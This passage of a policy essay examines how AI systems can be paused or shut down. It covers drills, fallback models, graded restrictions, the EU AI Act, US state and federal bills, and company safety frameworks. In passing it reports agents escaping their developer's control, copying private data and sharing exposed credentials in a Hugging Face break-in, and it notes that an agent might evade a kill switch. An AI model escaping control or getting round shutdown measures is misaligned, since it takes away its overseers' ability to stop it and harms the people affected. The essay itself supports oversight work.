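| Agent controlling machines or money | May leave an action half-finished | Complete or reverse the current step, then hand over to a person or simpler software |

Greenblatt's argument fits research clusters best, because the company that chooses the downtime also bears most of the delay. It fits business interfaces poorly. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could break customers' applications and lead those customers to switch to a competitor. An agent that controls a machine needs a safe way to stop, since cutting it off mid-movement could cause the accident the pause was meant to prevent.

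Always-on personal agents can reach as many people as consumer chat, and they can also spend money. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). More than 10 million people had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, by October 2026, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). If each Muse account ran one session a day and every false alarm stopped the whole service for four hours, a 99.9% uptime target would require fewer than one false alarm in 1.8 billion sessions, which no monitor is likely to achieve.

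Meta could stop individual agents instead of all of them, or let them all keep reading and drafting while it blocked payments and outgoing messages. Users would then lose little if the stop was a false alarm, though someone who had left an agent to pay a bill on the day it was due might still owe a late fee.

### Shutdown drills

In a shutdown drill, staff stop an AI system to test the procedure and find out who depends on the system. Greenblatt compares drills to the brief scheduled interruptions that software engineers use to expose forgotten dependencies. Google plans outages for the same reason.

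One successful drill is weak evidence that a shutdown will work reliably. Staff would need 29 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 10%. With one drill a year, that would take 29 years, by which time the system would have changed completely. But 29 ten-minute drills would take less than five hours, so even a service with a 99.9% uptime target could fit them into one year. A drill might have exposed the fault that stopped OpenAI's automatic shutdown from working in September 2026.

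Drills are a poor test of whether managers will order a real stop. Staff can schedule a drill for a quiet hour, when nobody has to explain lost revenue or defend an uncertain warning. OpenAI recognised this problem in its December 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which set out plans for safety drills at least once a year to build "muscle memory" and to test the company's responses against the pressures of its business and culture.

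OpenAI no longer listed drills among its accountability measures in the 2025 version. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a plan for detecting, investigating and reporting safety incidents but does not mention drills or restart times. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to developing internal procedures for incident scenarios. Neither company appears to have published the results of a safety shutdown drill.

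After an outage caused by an automatic update, OpenAI said it was preparing regular disaster recovery drills. These drills practice restoring a service quickly, whereas a safety drill has to show that staff can stop the service and keep it stopped.

The published restart times also come from ordinary faults. In July 2025, OpenAI's engineers reversed a faulty code change, and the disruption lasted about 20 minutes for gpt-4.1-mini and 35 minutes for ChatGPT's search feature (OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025)). Restarting after OpenAI's safety pauses in 2026, however, took weeks.

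Governments and research institutes have held table-top exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia joined a US government exercise on an AI cyberattack in June 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants had to respond to unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory.

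RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Participants struggled to decide when the attacks amounted to a national crisis. Acting against the developer would also have forced the government to admit its own failure. Such exercises can reveal disputes over who has the authority to stop a model, but they cannot test whether the software would actually stop.

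A company may have little time to take a model offline. OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* cites a June 2026 New York Times report that the White House had given Anthropic's executives less than 90 minutes to take down their newest AI.

### Falling back to a weaker model

A fallback model lowers the pause threshold by making a pause cheaper. In the earlier example, a pause would avoid half of a possible $1 billion loss. If a weaker model preserved 80% of the service's value during the pause, the cost of pausing would fall from $10 million to $2 million, and the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.4% for a company that bears the whole loss.

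The saving depends on keeping the fallback model ready. Staff have to test it with current tools and instructions, and make sure enough chips are available to run it. A customer's software may also rely on abilities that the weaker model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree in advance on substitutes, which could include ordinary software or human operators.

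The fallback model may also share the fault. During the Hugging Face break-in, an internal research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset, so replacing the research model with Sol would not have removed the problem. If the fallback in the example had a one-in-four chance of sharing the fault completely, the threshold would rise from 0.4% to about 0.53%, still far below the 2% threshold without a fallback.

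An older model used as a fallback can misbehave more often than the newer one it replaces. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as the older Sol. The older model may still be the safer choice, because it is less able to do damage when it misbehaves. But a company needs to test whether the older model has the same fault before switching to it.

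### Restrictions short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to have options that they could use without waiting for evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown. They called these options deployment corrections:

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block suspicious accounts, or serve only approved customers |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
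| Limits on capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, or restrict how independently the model can act |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or remove web browsing and other tools |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or delete it |

In one hypothetical case, people use a model's agents to destabilise a small country. The developer limits requests per hour but exempts approved customers, such as emergency services. In another case, attackers could break into the approved accounts, so the developer has to withdraw the model from everyone. An exemption protects essential users only if attackers and misbehaving agents cannot exploit it.

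The paper also warned that companies could become less willing to withdraw models as more products came to depend on them. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either. The paper's proposals work only when the developer controls access to the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough computing power can run an unrestricted copy. Participants in RAND's exercises faced this problem when a second, openly available model appeared with the same abilities.

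Later proposals follow the same graded approach. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that the tiered safety measures in AI companies' policies could help China put its emergency planning into practice. OpenAI is building monitoring that responds differently to different levels of misbehaviour. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs.

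MuleSoft says its order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, but an agent may find credentials that the product does not control. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with other agents.

A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is to make chips that work only with valid authorisation. This could stop a model that had escaped every software control, if the chips resisted tampering. But a fault in the licensing system could also shut down a very large number of chips by mistake.

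Even a limited safeguard can disrupt a service. OpenAI reported that an interaction between the automated systems that allocate its computing capacity disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. A protective circuit breaker had earlier paused some of those systems' scheduling.

### Who pays for a safety pause

O'Brien and colleagues recommend a contract clause that allows a developer to restrict or withdraw a model for safety reasons. Such a clause could protect the developer from breach-of-contract claims, but customers would still lose money.

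A developer has a reason to delay a necessary safety pause if the pause counts in full against the promised uptime, but exempting all safety pauses gives it less reason to avoid false stops. A compromise would exempt a fixed number of hours of safety pauses a year and require the developer to explain each pause afterwards, as California's electricity companies must do after a shutoff.

Insurance could spread the cost of rare pauses, but it can't make frequent ones cheap. Suppose a business loses $10,000 for every hour without AI. Two four-hour pauses a year would cost it $80,000, which an insurer might cover for a somewhat higher premium. With 219 such pauses a year, the loss would be $8.76 million, and the premium would have to exceed that.

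Many existing insurance policies have waiting periods that would exclude a four-hour pause. An insurer would also face claims from many customers at once if a widely used model stopped. It could reduce those claims by offering cheaper cover to businesses that regularly test a fallback.

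## Laws and company policies for pausing AI

Contracts and insurance can divide the cost of a pause, but they do not determine who may order one. As of December 2026, the European Union (EU) can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose AI model, but most of its rules for particular uses of AI do not apply yet. The United States has no federal law specifically for ordering AI pauses, and the main state laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In most cases, the company still decides whether to pause.

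### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets essential services. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, the provider of such a system must design it so that a person can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". If someone stops an agent halfway through a payment, for example, the system may not be in a safe state.

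Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall its system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act. Article 93 gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

| Provision | Who can stop the system | On what evidence | How fast | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The person the user organisation assigns to oversee it | That person's judgement | At once | The organisation and people who rely on the system |
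| Article 20 | The provider | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | Immediately | The provider and its customers |
| Article 93 | The Commission | Whatever makes the measure "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed deadline | The provider and its customers |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives people the means to stop a system but does not require them to stop it. Workers at the Richmond refinery had similar authority to stop work, and they left the decision to their managers.

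Article 20 applies only when a system breaks the rules, but a system can be dangerous without breaking them. Article 82 partly fills this gap by letting a national authority order the operator to remove a risk from a system that complies with the Act. The authority must first evaluate the system but does not have to prove a breach, so it can avoid the circular burden of proof that arose at Davis-Besse.

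Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale risk before it can require a provider to reduce that risk, but oddly the article sets no such test for requiring the provider to withdraw the model. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would still have trouble defending a withdrawal on weaker grounds. It may hold talks with the provider first and accept binding promises instead. A provider that refuses a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

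Only the Commission's power is in force so far, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on the same day, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems on the market before then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private company could therefore keep running an older high-risk system for years without the stop button that Article 14 requires. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments also expanded the role of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

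### State laws in California and New York

California nearly required developers to be able to shut down their models. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

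The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, so they would have had to think about unnecessary shutdowns as well as failures to shut down when needed. It did not cover copies of a model outside the developer's control, which no shutdown order could have stopped.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

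A year later he signed SB 53, which does not require a shutdown capability. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it injures or kills someone, but a model deceiving its developer to evade controls can qualify separately. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it as a loss of control.

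In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this provision, the bill's strongest, and brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

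Both laws let the developer decide whether to stop, using whatever evidence it chooses and with no deadline. The developer and its users bear the cost of stopping. California has much stronger powers over robotaxis because it can suspend a company's permit.

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that finds a pause too expensive could therefore rewrite the rule that requires it, and the penalty for ignoring the rule may be smaller than the cost of the pause.

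### Proposals in Congress

Federal legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House might resist a bill.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

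According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the grounds for an order include a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Of these, only a loss of control would let the government act before anyone suffers serious harm.

Under a bipartisan bill, a developer without a working kill switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). The larger penalty comes to $7.3 billion a year, which is less than OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A large developer might therefore lose more by shutting down all its models than by paying the penalty, much as fines at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant cost less than replacement power. An order covering one model would be cheaper to obey, and open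 defiance would have consequences beyond the penalty.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, focuses on oversight. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and ongoing risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size.

Anthropic had meanwhile been sending lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's much narrower power to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping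 its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk.

| Proposal | Who can stop the model | On what evidence | How fast | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | When the department issues an order | The developer and its users |
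| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | When the court rules | The developer and its users, whose losses the court must consider |

The two bills would have applied differently to OpenAI's agents in July. The agents had escaped their developer's control, so the Department of Homeland Security could probably have ordered a shutdown once it knew. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to show that the agents might soon do more than $1 billion in damage. If an evaluator had recognised the danger when the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July and taken the full 72 hours to report it, the department would have heard on 11 July, leaving only about two days to go to court before the break-in ended.

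### How much proof the government should need

Government restrictions had already led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, without any of these laws. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's new Fable 5 model, and the Commerce Department responded by restricting foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions later that month.

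Supporters of a high standard of proof can point to how that decision was made. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export control law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw little sign of a reasoned or transparent process. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reported that Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of heavy AI regulation, warned that unexplained orders would make companies delay new models.

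The government could also use such a power to punish a company. EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the administration had repeatedly singled out Anthropic, and the August ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon supports that concern. Requiring the government to convince a court first would make such abuse harder.

A high standard also protects users. In the earlier example, a pause would avoid half the damage from a $1 billion accident. A court that required the accident to be more likely than not would be far too strict if the pause cost $10 million, but right if it cost $250 million. A long shutdown of a widely used model could easily cost that much, since the Microsoft outage of November 2026 may have cost $7 billion.

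The same calculation supports the case against a high standard of proof, because some AI accidents could do far more than $1 billion in damage. If the possible loss were $100 billion, the $250 million pause would be worthwhile at a probability of only 0.5%. A fixed requirement for strong proof doesn't account for the size of the possible loss. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

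The draft would also make the government's case hard to prove. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running. A judge would have to consider that harm anyway when deciding whether the risk was serious and imminent, but Calvin is right that the instruction covers only the harm from blocking the model.

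Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly, as they can in workplace safety emergencies, and that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power. US workplace safety law allows a faster procedure than the draft seems to offer. A court can stop a dangerous activity before the employer has had a chance to respond, but only for up to five days. A similar rule for AI would limit the cost of a mistaken stop and still give the company a prompt hearing.

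Anthropic's position has since changed. In a November essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to use a well-defined administrative process to block the training, internal use or public release of a model that poses an "unacceptable risk". This standard looks looser than the one in October's draft, but vaguer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but expects disputes over individual decisions, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

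Critics had also objected that Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Cimino promised to revise that part and give states a clearer role in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Amodei went further, wanting states to be free to adopt stricter rules in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This liability is weaker than that of California's electricity companies, which can owe damages without being negligent. A developer that reasonably decided to keep a model running despite a warning might not have to pay for the harm it caused.

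### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that signers had promised outside testing "where appropriate" and had agreed to share alerts about serious incidents.

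The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so it does not establish when or how quickly a signer must stop a model. Each company still decides for itself whether to pause, and shares the cost with its customers. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still help, since one company's warning might lead another to check its own models.

### What the companies have promised

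The leading developers' frameworks mostly set conditions for building or releasing a model. They are less specific about withdrawing one that people already use.

| | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3, 2026) | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Internal governance bodies |
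| Evidence for a halt | A model reaches "critical" capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | A model reaches a critical capability level without an adequate safety case |
| What stops | Further development | Development, for a time | Public release |
| Models already in use | Safeguards must remain adequate | Regular risk reports cover them | Staff may update the safety case and safeguards |
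| Can rivals' conduct relax it? | Yes, for some safeguards | Yes, because the delay depends on Anthropic being ahead | Yes, because adoption may depend on what others do |

None of the three sets a deadline for withdrawing a model from customers. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is much faster, but it covers research runs. Each company and its customers would bear the cost of a pause, which could give the company a reason to interpret its own conditions generously.

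Anthropic made a firmer promise in its earlier, 2025 policy. If it could not adequately protect a deployed model even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. It would also hold back the training of more capable models until the required safeguards were ready. However, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was already creating the same danger without equivalent protection.

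Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to stop regardless of what other developers did. It separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

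That argument works better for some dangers than for others. If a rival sells an equally capable model that can help people build weapons, withdrawing Anthropic's model may prevent little of the harm, which raises the threshold for pausing. But if the fault is in Anthropic's own model, as it was in the flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, withdrawing the model removes most of the danger whatever rivals do. A company therefore has little reason to relax its rules for such faults because of its rivals' conduct.

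Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He prefers to slow it down. One of his proposals is a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would apply automatically, without anyone having to show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day version.

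Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the longer wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Anthropic has also postponed one large training run by six weeks, which the group expects to delay such AI by only two or three days because other research continues. The estimates come from the group's own model and are very uncertain. None of these measures would interrupt a model that customers already use.

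### Outside evaluators without the power to stop

Amodei also wants the law to require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic already does this for six people from METR, the research group that helped review OpenAI's July incident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four groups. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

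These evaluators cannot order a pause, but their warnings can change the estimate of danger that managers use to decide. Suppose managers put the chance of a serious fault at 1% and would pause a model at 2%. An evaluator warns them in 80% of cases with a fault and 10% of cases without one. A warning then raises the probability to about 7.5%, well above the threshold. If the evaluator instead warned in half of the cases without a fault, a warning would raise it to only 1.6%, and the managers could reasonably keep the model running.

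When an evaluator gives no warning, the probability in the first case falls to about 0.2%, which makes managers more confident about continuing. That confidence is justified only if the evaluator could have seen the fault. OpenAI's agreements limit each group's work to an agreed scope, so a company could easily mistake a lack of warnings for evidence about systems that no outsider had examined.

Evaluators can also pass information between teams. At OpenAI, for example, an evaluator might have told the people handling the July outage what another team had seen in May. Evaluators could also ask staff for written reasons when they decide to continue. OpenAI's report on the June decision did not include any.

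Evaluators with access may still miss a danger, as the NRC's inspectors did at Davis-Besse. A report published weeks after an incident may also come too late, because a run can do its damage in hours.

Evaluators may hesitate to warn a company that chooses and pays them. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, and would not require evaluators to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Mowshowitz added that an evaluator picked by the company might be the government's only source of information from inside it. Licensing by a public agency, which Amodei now accepts for some outside testing, would reduce that problem.

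A company could make warnings more effective without giving evaluators the power to stop a model. It could give them 24-hour access to the person who has that power, and require that person either to pause the system or to explain in writing, within a fixed time, why it should keep running.
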